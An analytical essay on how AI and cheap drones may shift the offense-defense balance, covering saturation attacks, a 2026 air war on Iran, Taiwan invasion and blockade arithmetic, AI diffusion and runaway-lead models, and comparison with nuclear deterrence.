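Calcara and colleagues were less sure about saturation. They pointed out that defenders can also use mass, and that guns, jammers and microwave weapons can engage many drones, but they conceded that large numbers "might very well yield an offensive advantage." They left out the smallest drones because their short range and light payloads limited them to tactical effects. Drones between these and larger ones such as the Reaper have since become central. Iran's Shahed-136, for example, weighs only about 200 kilograms but can fly more than 1,000 kilometers. It is no harder to shoot down than a Reaper, but its owner can afford to lose hundreds in a night.

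Their finding about avoiding detection therefore still looks sound, but the question they left open now matters more. Russia has often launched 700 missiles and drones in a day, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, by the Washington research center CSIS. Even at Ukraine's best interception rates of 80 to 90 percent, 70 to 140 of those could get through.

The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) argues more broadly that air war favors the defense. Aircraft have to land and can't occupy the sky, while defenders on the ground can hide their launchers among buildings and trees. Denying an enemy free use of the air is also easier than gaining it. This argument works best against crewed aircraft, because an attacker with one-way drones doesn't need control of the air. It also assumes the defenders can hold out, which Iran could not do.

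### The air war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets and Israel over 750, by CSIS's count. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped with the American strikes, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

The first day's total shows how fast a modern force can work through an existing target list, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI can build one, because the targets came from a list that the US military had kept for years. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Crews had to rest and aircraft needed maintenance, but CSIS also thinks the list was running out, and that it took time to find and check new targets and plan attacks on them.

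The United States also switched to much cheaper weapons as the campaign went on. At first it relied on long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. Once it had weakened Iran's air defenses, its aircraft could fly close enough to drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each. Air defenses can therefore be valuable even if they shoot down few aircraft, because they force the attacker to use expensive, scarce weapons. TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed in New Report* reports an estimate that the United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, about a third of its stock.

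### The Minab school

One of the strikes on February 28 hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports that cite American officials and blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The strike is strong evidence that terrible mistakes can happen in a fast campaign with AI support, but it doesn't show how often AI causes them.

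If the officials are right that the intelligence was outdated, better image recognition might not have prevented the strike, because software can correctly match a building to a record that wrongly lists it as military. Someone has to check the record, and 1,000 targets in a day leave an average of 86 seconds for each. But the military already had the list, so it could have checked the records before the war. At half an hour per target, about 60 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one working day.

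Mistakes have continued. On December 4, an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz through "incorrect targeting," according to the military's preliminary assessment (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Nothing in the assessment suggests that AI was involved, but the incident shows that a very advanced force can still misidentify its own aircraft when missiles and drones are in the air.

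### Iran's reply

By the fourth day, Iran had launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases. The rate then dropped sharply. JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, from an American institute that favors close ties with Israel, reports a 90 percent fall in ballistic missile launches. Israel said it had disabled 70 percent of Iran's launchers by the sixteenth day. CSIS adds that Iran may also have been saving its weapons, and that the killing of its leaders may have disrupted its command. In the salvo equations, attacks on launchers reduce the number of incoming weapons before the defender has to use any interceptors.

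The defenders stopped most of what Iran did launch. Wouters reports that the Gulf states counted more than 300 missiles and 2,300 drones in 12 days and intercepted around 90 percent, so about 260 got through. Iranian weapons destroyed a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar, about the price of 31,000 drones at $35,000 each. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes hits on radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at bases in five Gulf states.

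Losing radars also makes the remaining interceptors less effective. RUSI, the British defense institute, counted at least a dozen damaged radars and satellite terminals in March, and warned that the defenders could not keep using 10 or 11 interceptors on one missile, or eight Patriots on one drone. It thought the United States would run out of interceptors for THAAD, its system against high-flying ballistic missiles, within about a month. A ceasefire in April came before that happened. After fighting resumed in July, CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put the stock at about 250, roughly half the prewar number Wouters lists. It also concluded that Iran's attacks had caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but had not reduced American and allied operations.

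Iran's experience fits the threshold in the table. Its salvos used up expensive interceptors and hit some valuable targets, but Iran could not keep firing salvos that exceeded the defenders' capacity while aircraft were destroying its launchers. An opponent with more launchers, better concealment or stronger air defenses might have done so.

### What the bombing achieved

At the start of the Iran war, the American secretary of state announced four aims: to destroy Iran's air force, its navy and its missile factories, and to severely reduce its ability to launch missiles. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls these aims in *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* (October 2026) and thinks the war achieved much of this. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimated the cost to the US military at about $40 billion by the June truce.

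The political results were much smaller. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day, but his son succeeded him and the government survived. Iran also found it could stop most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, with relatively few missiles, drones and mines. Xinhua's *Iran says U.S. fighter jet downed by friendly fire* (2026) reports that in early December a senior Iranian official said the strait would stay closed until the other side met seven conditions.

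That does not mean Iran won. Each side can hurt the other badly, but so far neither has been able to make the other give in. Shuker and Milburn's *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (2026) said in July that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace," which now looks too strong. The United States has its own blockade of Iranian ports, and in September Iran offered to reopen the strait within seven days if Washington lifted the blockade, waived oil sanctions and observed a ceasefire (PBS News, *Iran has suggested a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). By November the talks had frozen (Outlook India, *Iran War Stalemate*, 2026).

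### Why water exposes an invader more than land

An invader crossing a strait loses most of the ways soldiers survive a kill zone on land. Troops aboard a ship can't dig in, shelter in cellars or advance in groups of two or three, and one or two hits can kill hundreds of them and sink their vehicles. Hammes adds that defenders can hide land-based missiles among buildings and hills while the ships they target sail in the open, and that a land force can store more missiles at lower cost. He expects the defender's advantage to be greatest in narrow waters, where cheap short-range weapons and mines are enough, and to shrink farther from shore.

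*The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms*, an article by the retired US Navy commander Viscovich, describes how exposed ships are in the Strait of Hormuz. The strait is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and mines, missiles, fast boats and drones can threaten ships from a wide arc along its whole length of about 90 nautical miles.

Despite his doubts about technology on land, Biddle accepts a version of this argument. Calcara and colleagues quote an article in which he and Ivan Oelrich write that the sky and the sea are much simpler backgrounds than land. Ships and aircraft are therefore easier to find than land-based missiles.

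Military planners worry most about Taiwan. The strait between it and China is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. A ship sailing at 15 knots needs almost five hours to cross, while an anti-ship missile flying at 900 kilometers per hour needs about nine minutes. Suppose China sends 100 ships, each ship can stop four missiles, and two hits put a ship out of action. By the salvo equation, China would lose no ships if Taiwan fired 400 missiles, 50 if it fired 500, and all 100 if it fired 600.

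The same threshold gives China a strong reason to attack the launchers first. If Taiwan starts with 600 missiles and Chinese strikes destroy a third of them, the whole fleet gets across. If decoys and constant movement limit the loss to a sixth, half the fleet is lost. The invasion could therefore turn on whether AI helps China find launchers more than it helps Taiwan hide them. (Real results would be less abrupt, because some missiles always leak through and others hit ships that are already sinking.)

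China would also have to repeat the crossing for as long as its troops needed supplies. If it lost 5 percent of its remaining transports on each round trip and could not replace them, it would have 36 percent left after 20 trips. Aircraft could carry some of the supplies, but large aircraft are vulnerable too.

Cogan and Panda warn that Taiwan's advantage from drones could shrink, since China is expanding its own drone forces and developing countermeasures. American ships coming to help Taiwan would also have to sail within range of missiles hidden on the Chinese mainland, leaving them about as exposed as the invasion fleet.

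### Blockade

China could avoid most of these dangers by blockading Taiwan instead of landing there. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and the ships bringing it, rather than a Chinese landing force, would have to cross dangerous water. China could threaten these ships with missiles, drones and submarines while keeping most of its own fleet at a distance. Hammes thinks mining an enemy's ports may be the most effective naval offensive, because small underwater drones could lay mines programmed to attack only certain kinds of ship.

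The exposure argument also applies to a blockade, because cheap, accurate weapons favor whoever wants to stop movement over whoever needs to move. These weapons help the defender in an invasion, but they help the attacker in a blockade if the defender can't live without imports.

The Strait of Hormuz shows how hard it is to break a determined blockade. Even after losing most of its navy, Iran could keep commercial ships away by making the passage too dangerous. The US Navy began escorting merchant ships through the strait in May but paused the operation after a day. The war also shows how slowly blockades work. Iran and the United States have each been blocking the other's trade for months, and neither has yielded. Taiwan has less fuel and farmland than Iran, so it might have less time. A blockade would still give Taiwan and its partners weeks or months to respond, and China would have to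 decide whether to sink neutral ships.

### Destroying and conquering

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford, calls the Iran campaign a test of the "American Way of War," according to Wouters. The theory is that precise strikes, helped by AI, can make a government give in within days, so that the attacker controls the country without sending an army. Wouters mentions Venezuela as a case where American pressure did make a government comply. In 1999, Serbia withdrew its forces from Kosovo after 78 days of NATO bombing, although the possibility of a ground invasion and the loss of Russian support may also have influenced its decision. Coercion from the air seems to work best when the demand is limited, since a government that expects to lose its power or its country has much less reason to comply.

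The distinction also matters for deterrence. A state can deter an attack by making it likely to fail, which strategists call denial, or by threatening unacceptable damage in return, which they call punishment. Anti-ship missiles on Taiwan's coast are an example of denial. Iran's attacks on oil facilities and its closure of Hormuz are closer to punishment, and they did not stop the air campaign that had provoked them. Schneider thinks Taiwan and other American allies may do better buying weapons that make an invasion more painful instead of copying America's long-range strike forces.

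A state can be very good at attacking from a distance and still find it hard to conquer territory. Saturation attacks raise first-strike advantage, because the side that destroys the other's launchers and radars first faces a smaller salvo in return. They make conquest easier only if an army is ready to follow, as Azerbaijan's was in 2020, and that army still has to face whatever the bombing missed. The United States and Israel had struck more than 15,000 targets in Iran by the fourteenth day, yet Iran still had enough weapons to keep merchant ships out of the strait. An invasion fleet would have to carry thousands of soldiers through waters like these, and keep crossing them for as long as the occupation lasted.

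## What changes when several states have advanced AI

The machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it. Once both sides had it and combined it with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) uses this example to show that a weapon's effect can depend on who else has it. The effect of AI could also depend on whether one state has it alone, rivals have it equally, or rivals get it later.

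### One owner, equal owners and followers

Suppose that before AI, an attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender to conquer it. Let a be the factor by which AI multiplies the value of each dollar spent on attacking, and d the factor for each dollar spent on defending. The attacker now has to spend

3 × d / a

times as much as the defender. A state without AI has a factor of 1. The table uses invented factors, and a state that lags gets half of the leader's gain.

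| Who has advanced AI | Ratio needed if AI helps defense more (a = 1.5, d = 2) | Ratio needed if AI helps attack more (a = 2, d = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Only the attacker | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only the defender | 6 | 4.5 |
| Both equally | 4 | 2.25 |
| Both, but the defender lags | 3 | 1.9 |
| Both, but the attacker lags | 4.8 | 3 |

Equal access to AI leaves the offense-defense balance unchanged only if AI helps attack and defense by the same factor. There is little reason to expect that, because attackers and defenders use the same software for different jobs. Defenders need recognition models to pick out vehicles moving in the open, while attackers need them to find drone crews and launchers that keep still. The war in Ukraine suggests that a settled land front belongs in the middle column, but a surprise attack across a thinly held border might belong in the last one.

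The middle column also shows how a war in which only one side has AI can mislead observers. An attacker that alone has AI needs only a 2:1 advantage, so observers might conclude that AI favors offense, even though conquest becomes harder than it was before AI once both sides have it. They could make the same mistake about drones by generalizing from Azerbaijan's victory in 2020.

A lead in AI matters less where defense is easier. Suppose the leader's forces are twice as effective per dollar as its rival's. If, without the lead, conquest would require outspending the rival 4:1, the leader still has to spend twice as much as the rival. If it would require only 1.5:1, the leader can conquer a rival that spends a third more than it does.

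The advantage a state gains from being several months ahead in AI depends on how quickly AI makes forces more effective. If AI doubles the effectiveness of forces every two years, a state that is eight months ahead has a 26 percent advantage. If the doubling takes eight months, the same lead gives a twofold advantage, and if it takes two months, a sixteenfold one. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay about economic growth, compares this to the Tour de France, where a fixed gap in seconds becomes a longer gap in meters as the riders speed up downhill.

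A small lead can also have a sudden effect. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of planning depth, the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably work out. A supply route might look attractive but lead to disaster at the seventh decision. Software that plans five decisions ahead would choose it, and an opponent whose software plans eight ahead could set the trap. The first side's software would detect the trap only if it planned at least seven decisions ahead, so improving it from five to six would make no difference.

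### A coalition of equals

With several states, conquest also depends on who allies with whom. Suppose four states each have one unit of force and equally good AI, and allies' forces add up. If conquest requires a 3:1 advantage in force, two allies can't conquer a third state even if the fourth does nothing. Three allies would have just enough force to conquer the fourth, but they would have to commit all of it and trust one another while their armies were away. They would also need any fifth state of the same size to stay out, because its help for the victim would cut their advantage to 1.5:1.

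If an attacker needs only a 1.5:1 advantage in forces to conquer a state, any two states can conquer a third as long as the fourth stays out. Each state then has a reason to find a partner before the others do.

The fourth state can restrain the attackers without sending any help to the victim, because it could invade them while their forces are busy. Let R be the ratio that conquest requires. Two allies need R units to conquer the third state and 1/R units at home to stop the fourth, if one shared reserve can protect them both. They have two units, so they fall short by

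R + 1/R − 2 = (R − 1)² / R.

| Ratio needed for conquest | Units needed for the attack | Units needed at home | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 2:1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5:1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1.2:1 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The shortfall disappears only at 1:1, so a hostile bystander does restrain the allies. But at 1.5:1 they fall only slightly short. If distance lets the fourth state send only half its force, the allies need a third of a unit at home and can attack with a sixth of a unit to spare. At 3:1, they would fail even if the fourth state had no army.

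A single state with an AI lead faces a similar calculation. Suppose its three rivals still have one unit each. To conquer one of them, its force must be worth 3 units if an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage, or 1.5 units if an attacker needs 1.5:1. If the other two would invade it together in the meantime, it needs about 3.7 or 2.8 units instead. The threat of intervention therefore nearly doubles the force required where attack is easy, but adds only about a fifth where attack is hard.

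Real allies coordinate badly and distrust one another, which mostly hurts the side organizing an attack. States may also misjudge the force ratio they need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Horowitz expects them to assume the worst about their rivals. That might make them cautious, but two states that overrated their own AI could attack together at 3:1, believing they needed only 1.5:1.

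### What decides who has usable AI

Training the most capable general models takes enormous computing power, so access depends first on chips and the electricity to run them. Pruet and colleagues observe that only a few countries produce such models, although many groups are not far behind. If the abilities that matter most in war need far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them, and other states could become militarily irrelevant. If they need little computing, even small groups could develop dangerous capabilities.

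Comparing two countries' AI capacity in a crisis would require more than counting chips. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a country can produce model output of a given quality, which they call National Inference Compute. They also suggest measuring Compute Mobilization Latency, which is how long it takes for a country's computing capacity to become available after the government decides to use it for a national purpose. A state with fewer chips but a shorter delay might be able to run more AI in the first week of a war.

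An AI ability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which they call the access effect. But the same progress gives the biggest spenders better models for their money, so followers can gain an ability without catching up. They catch up when a task has a ceiling beyond which a better model makes no practical difference. Software that reads handwritten digits reached that point in the early 2000s.

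Beyond some point, better AI may not make a drone any better at hitting a truck in plain view. The contest between finding and hiding probably has no such limit, because a decoy works only until the enemy's software improves. Pilz and colleagues note that a slight advantage can bring outsized rewards when one side's gain is the other's loss. States that trail in AI might therefore catch up in drone guidance but stay behind in deception.

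Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, spread abilities even faster. In late 2026 the best of them are some months behind the leading closed models. Anyone with suitable chips can run one, and the developer can't take it back. But armies also need software that has no civilian equivalent, such as Horowitz's example of algorithms that manage a battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, he notes, needs protection against jamming and false signals before soldiers can rely on it. He expects commercial AI to spread quickly and purely military AI to give its first owners a longer advantage.

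An army also needs machines to run the software. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI's military importance depends on whether it changes the rate at which forces destroy each other, not on the size of the model. A modest model in a million drones could matter more than the world's best model in a data center. In an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. The Pentagon planned to reach 300,000 by 2027, about 3 percent of what Ukraine expects to make in 2026. The Chinese figure is not a count of military drones, so it is better evidence of China's industrial capacity than of what its army has.

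Combat data for training recognition models are harder to buy. Ferguson thinks Ukraine has the best military training data in the world and that China is badly short of such data because it has not fought a war since 1979. A state can get some from an ally, as China may from Russia, but data about one enemy and landscape may not be useful for another.

Even a state with all of these things may fail to use them. In an interview with Pruet and colleagues, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared such a military to a person with a wired jaw in front of a feast. According to Horowitz's theory of "adoption capacity", a military innovation spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more it disrupts the organization. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was so committed to battleships that it first used carrier planes mainly as spotters for their guns, while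 Japan and the United States turned carriers into floating airfields. By the same reasoning, software that sorts drone video is easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's career, but replacing fighter squadrons with drone swarms would be harder because it would threaten the pilots who run the air force.

### Where the main powers stand

The United States has the strongest position in general AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes clear leaders emerging in AI investment, performance and adoption, and makes American dominance the goal. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the country has more than five million chips dedicated to AI, and think private spending on advanced AI may exceed the military research budget of almost every state. Ferguson's main doubt is whether American armed forces, which are built around a small number of very expensive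 ships and aircraft, can use this advantage to produce cheap weapons.

About 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. China also receives nearly 70 percent of AI patents, though the number of patents is a poor measure of their quality.

China's army seems less sure of itself. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles that Chinese military journals published between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles describe a shortage of real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat, as well as inadequate algorithms and commanders who don't understand AI. Proposed remedies include synthetic data and sending personnel to work on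 civilian AI projects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that journal articles may not match what units do. Researchers who want more data also have a reason to stress how little they have, and the evidence predates the most recent models.

Ferguson puts Russia in the worst position of any major power. About a million people, many of them highly skilled, left after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and he says the country lags badly in chips, data centers and models. But Russia has been able to compete in a drone war despite its weakness in frontier AI, as the successes of its Rubikon drone unit in 2025 show.

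Experts disagree about how middle powers will fare. Horowitz thinks wealthy countries with small populations, such as Australia and Israel, have a lot to gain from machines that replace soldiers. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht predicts that countries without their own frontier models will remain customers while countries that have them pull further ahead. Both could be right, because Horowitz wrote about narrow applications and Leicht is worried about the most general models. Ferguson thinks western Europe is weak in both drones and AI.

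Ukraine is the best example for those who are optimistic about middle powers. It had regained the overall advantage in drones by May 2026 without a frontier model of its own, helped by combat data and close contact between soldiers and manufacturers. But it depended on foreign money and technology, so its success doesn't show that a middle power could do the same if its suppliers turned against it.

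### The case for a runaway lead

All of the ratios above are based on the assumption that a lead stays limited. If AI can speed up both research and the production of robots, a small lead might keep growing until no defensive advantage could offset it.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) explains that it can make sense to use AI systems on a research problem even if each attempt is far less likely to succeed than a good human team, because attempts are so cheap. A state with ten times the computing power could make ten times as many attempts. If some of those attempts improve the AI itself, the next round goes faster. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how this compounding could turn a small American lead into a much larger one.

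According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and substantially superhuman AI during a rapid acceleration. That lead would bring new weapons and the means to build them in quantity. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagines robot factories that multiply rapidly and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The leading state could then destroy a rival's armed forces without heavy losses of its own, which writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage.

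The economic part of the argument has a simple mathematical form. Today more output mostly doesn't create more workers. If robots can do all the work, a state can invest its output in more robots, which produce more output, and so its growth rate rises as its economy gets bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

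where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose that the leader starts with an output of 2 and the follower with 1, and that k is 0.05 per year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 2 | 101 |

If both states spend the same share of output on their forces, the leader can overcome a 3:1 defensive advantage in year 5. A 30:1 advantage would delay conquest by less than five years. The equation can't hold all the way to year 10, when it implies infinite output for the leader, but the argument depends on only a few years of such growth.

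Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the RAND Corporation, examined when a lead in AI fades and when it grows. In the simplest version of the model, with plenty of hardware, two gaps separate the leader from the follower. One is in the quality of AI and the other in how widely each economy uses it. Copying shrinks the gaps at yearly rates of λ₁ and λ₂. But wider use provides experience that improves the AI, at a rate of β, and better AI leads to wider use, at a rate of ρ. The lead grows if

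βρ > λ₁λ₂.

Suppose both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year when left alone, so the product of the two rates is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the gaps halve about every seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is above 0.04, and the gaps double about every seven years. Because the gaps are logarithms, one doubling turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. In this model, a lead can therefore keep growing even if AI does not improve itself.

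In Sytsma's simulations, only about a fifth of the runs returned to parity. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly capital could adjust. These shares depend on the chosen inputs and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which a technology gap changes by itself evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60 percent of the runs assumed from the start that a lead in AI widens by itself. Those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The results are therefore much more informative about the effects of self-accelerating research than about whether it will happen, and they cover income but not war.

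### What could stop a runaway lead

Forethought considers diffusion the strongest objection to its own argument. Followers can copy technologies that the leader has to discover. If every country had the new technology, the rest of the world could trade together and outgrow the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. To stay ahead, a leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

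Most factories and workers are outside the leading country, so its AI companies would profit from helping foreign manufacturers, for example by helping German firms build robots in Germany, if the government let them. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the others only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version of that effort is a group of American allies extending today's controls on chip exports.

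Such a group could itself be split by a smaller coalition. If 51 of 100 equal participants can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to start, unless a shared ideology or a binding promise holds them together.

A lagging state could catch up by stealing the leader's AI, even if the leader sells nothing. Its spies would need only to copy the parameters of a trained model, as Soviet spies once copied the design of the atomic bomb. The state would also need enough chips to run the model, and its spies would have to be able to get at the secrets. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* predicts that leaks will fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know the secrets and the leader's AI will be better at stopping hackers.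 That prediction depends on the AI systems being loyal and secure.

The time needed to build factories gives followers a chance to copy the leader. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center, and a new drone design has little military effect until factories produce it in quantity. This reply assumes that robots won't greatly speed up construction, but according to the runaway argument, they will. Delay can also help the leader. In Sytsma's model, a hardware shortage sometimes protects a lead because the richer economy can invest more in scarce capacity and then learn more from using it. Cutting off foreign suppliers would hurt the leader at first, since no country makes every part of the chip supply chain. Forethought imagines output falling to a third, but thinks a leader might accept a short loss in return for lasting dominance.

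A frightened rival might also act before the gap becomes too wide, by sabotage or by war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers preventive war most plausible when the leader can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI improves gradually, but has a much stronger reason to attack first if crossing a threshold brings a sudden and decisive advantage. To stop the leader, the rival has to notice the danger in time, be able to reach the data centers or factories that matter, and be willing to risk retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons. The leader would also have a strong reason to hide how close it was to the threshold.

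## How the balance would differ from the nuclear era

Many scholars think nuclear weapons favor the defender, even though no state has a defense that could stop a large nuclear attack. Jervis explained why in his 1978 article on the security dilemma. Defeating a nuclear-armed state's army would not protect the victor's own cities from retaliation, so conquest makes no sense even where it is militarily possible. He argued that, as with a strong conventional defense, two rivals can both be secure, neither gains by striking first in a crisis, and security is cheap. In the 1970s the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national income on deterring a direct attack, and a superpower could offset a rival's expensive buildup by spending much less on protecting its own missiles.

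Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still use to retaliate after being attacked. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives three physical reasons why states can maintain them. Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, each does so much damage that an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them, and missiles are hard to intercept. Conventional forces strengthened by AI would protect a state by making an invasion fail rather than by threatening retaliation.

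### Punishment and denial

Nuclear deterrence therefore rests on punishment, and a strong conventional defense rests on denial. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a course lecture, calls this perhaps the most significant distinction in academic writing on nuclear deterrence. A simple calculation shows how the two work. Suppose a government would gain V from a conquest, expects to succeed with probability p, and would spend c on the war. It also thinks there is a probability q that the victim will retaliate and do damage L. The attack looks worthwhile if

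pV > c + qL.

Denial lowers the attacker's chance of success (p) or raises its losses from fighting (c), while punishment raises the expected damage from retaliation (qL). If the value of winning (V) is 100 and c is 20, denial alone deters the attack once the chance of success falls below 20 percent. With the same values, punishment can deter even an attacker who is certain to win. If retaliation would do damage of 10,000, a chance of retaliation just over 0.8 percent is enough.

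Experts disagree about how much to rely on such small probabilities. Press describes optimists, who think the mere possibility of retaliation will deter almost anyone, and pessimists, who want retaliation to be assured because deterrence also has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy. Nearly all nuclear-armed states have sided with the pessimists when building their own forces. China was the exception for decades but has begun to build a larger force that could survive an attack.

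Threats of denial are easier to believe than threats of nuclear retaliation. Soldiers can be expected to fire at an army that is advancing on them, but a government that launches nuclear missiles may bring about its own destruction. Its threat to launch them is least convincing when the stakes are small or the victim is an ally.

On the other hand, denial fails after much smaller weapon losses than nuclear deterrence does. In the earlier example of an invasion of Taiwan, losing a third of 600 anti-ship missiles let the whole Chinese fleet across. A nuclear force that lost 96 of its 100 missiles could still destroy several cities.

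| | Nuclear deterrence | Conventional defense strengthened by AI |
|---|---|---|
| What stops the attacker | Fear of retaliation against its cities | The expectation that the attack will fail |
| How many states can have it | Nine have nuclear weapons, not all of them equally safe from a first strike | Many, because drones and much of the software are cheap, though the best AI needs scarce chips |
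| Whether rivals can count its strength | Roughly, because silos, bombers and submarines are large and few | Poorly, because a drone's value depends on software that nobody outside can inspect |
| How fast it changes | Over years or decades | Sometimes within weeks |
| What failure costs | Possibly tens of millions of deaths within hours, on both sides | Territory or independence, usually after weeks or years of fighting |

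The last row is the reason to expect denial to deter less reliably. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the long peace after 1945, because the prospect of another world war was frightening enough. He wrote that a jump from the fiftieth floor may be more terrifying than one from the fifth, but anyone who likes being alive will avoid both. Jervis replied in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the victors of the Second World War were better off than if they had refused to fight, and that most people in the defeated countries survived and many later prospered. A conventional war also takes a long time to do enormous damage, so a government can hope to negotiate before its losses become unbearable.

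Jervis added that states without nuclear weapons would keep looking for ways to win quickly, and that occasionally a state would think it had found one. Germany in 1940 and Israel in 1967 did find one. Attackers could also look for a quick way to defeat a front full of drones. They would need only one method that the defender has not prepared for, and AI could help them look for it. A new method of attack would not make a nuclear war worth fighting unless the attacker could also escape retaliation.

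### AI alongside nuclear weapons

States will still have nuclear weapons, so AI adds to the nuclear balance instead of replacing it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear-armed states depends less on which is stronger than on which will accept a higher risk of escalation. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over issues that Russia cares about deeply. The same limit would apply to a state with a large AI lead, as long as its rivals could still retaliate.

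Nuclear weapons do much less to prevent smaller wars. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars call the stability-instability paradox. If both sides know that an all-out war would be suicidal, each may feel safer using lower levels of force because it doubts the other will escalate. Jervis mentions the border fighting between the Soviet Union and China, both nuclear powers, and Syria's attack on the Golan Heights in 1973, when Israel could not be sure the Syrians would stop there. More recently, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike.

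AI could make the paradox less dangerous by causing limited invasions to fail. A small state that can stop an armored column does not need an ally to threaten nuclear war on its behalf, so the ally does not have to decide whether to risk its own cities. But an aggressor could still use missile strikes and blockades.

A successful conventional defense could also lead a nuclear-armed attacker to threaten to use nuclear weapons if its army is about to collapse. Conventional strikes on radars, command posts or launchers that also serve nuclear forces are dangerous too, because the country under attack may not be able to tell whether its enemy is trying to win the battle or to prevent nuclear retaliation.

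### Finding every weapon

Lalwani lists three ways to defeat a second-strike force. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once in what strategists call a "splendid first strike," disable the networks that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles that survive.

Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argued that advances in accuracy and sensing are making counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's weapons instead of its cities, more feasible, and that nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent." According to figures Press gave later, two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a hardened Russian silo in 1985. With current guidance the chance is about 96 percent, so an attack on 100 silos would leave about 4 intact instead of 21.

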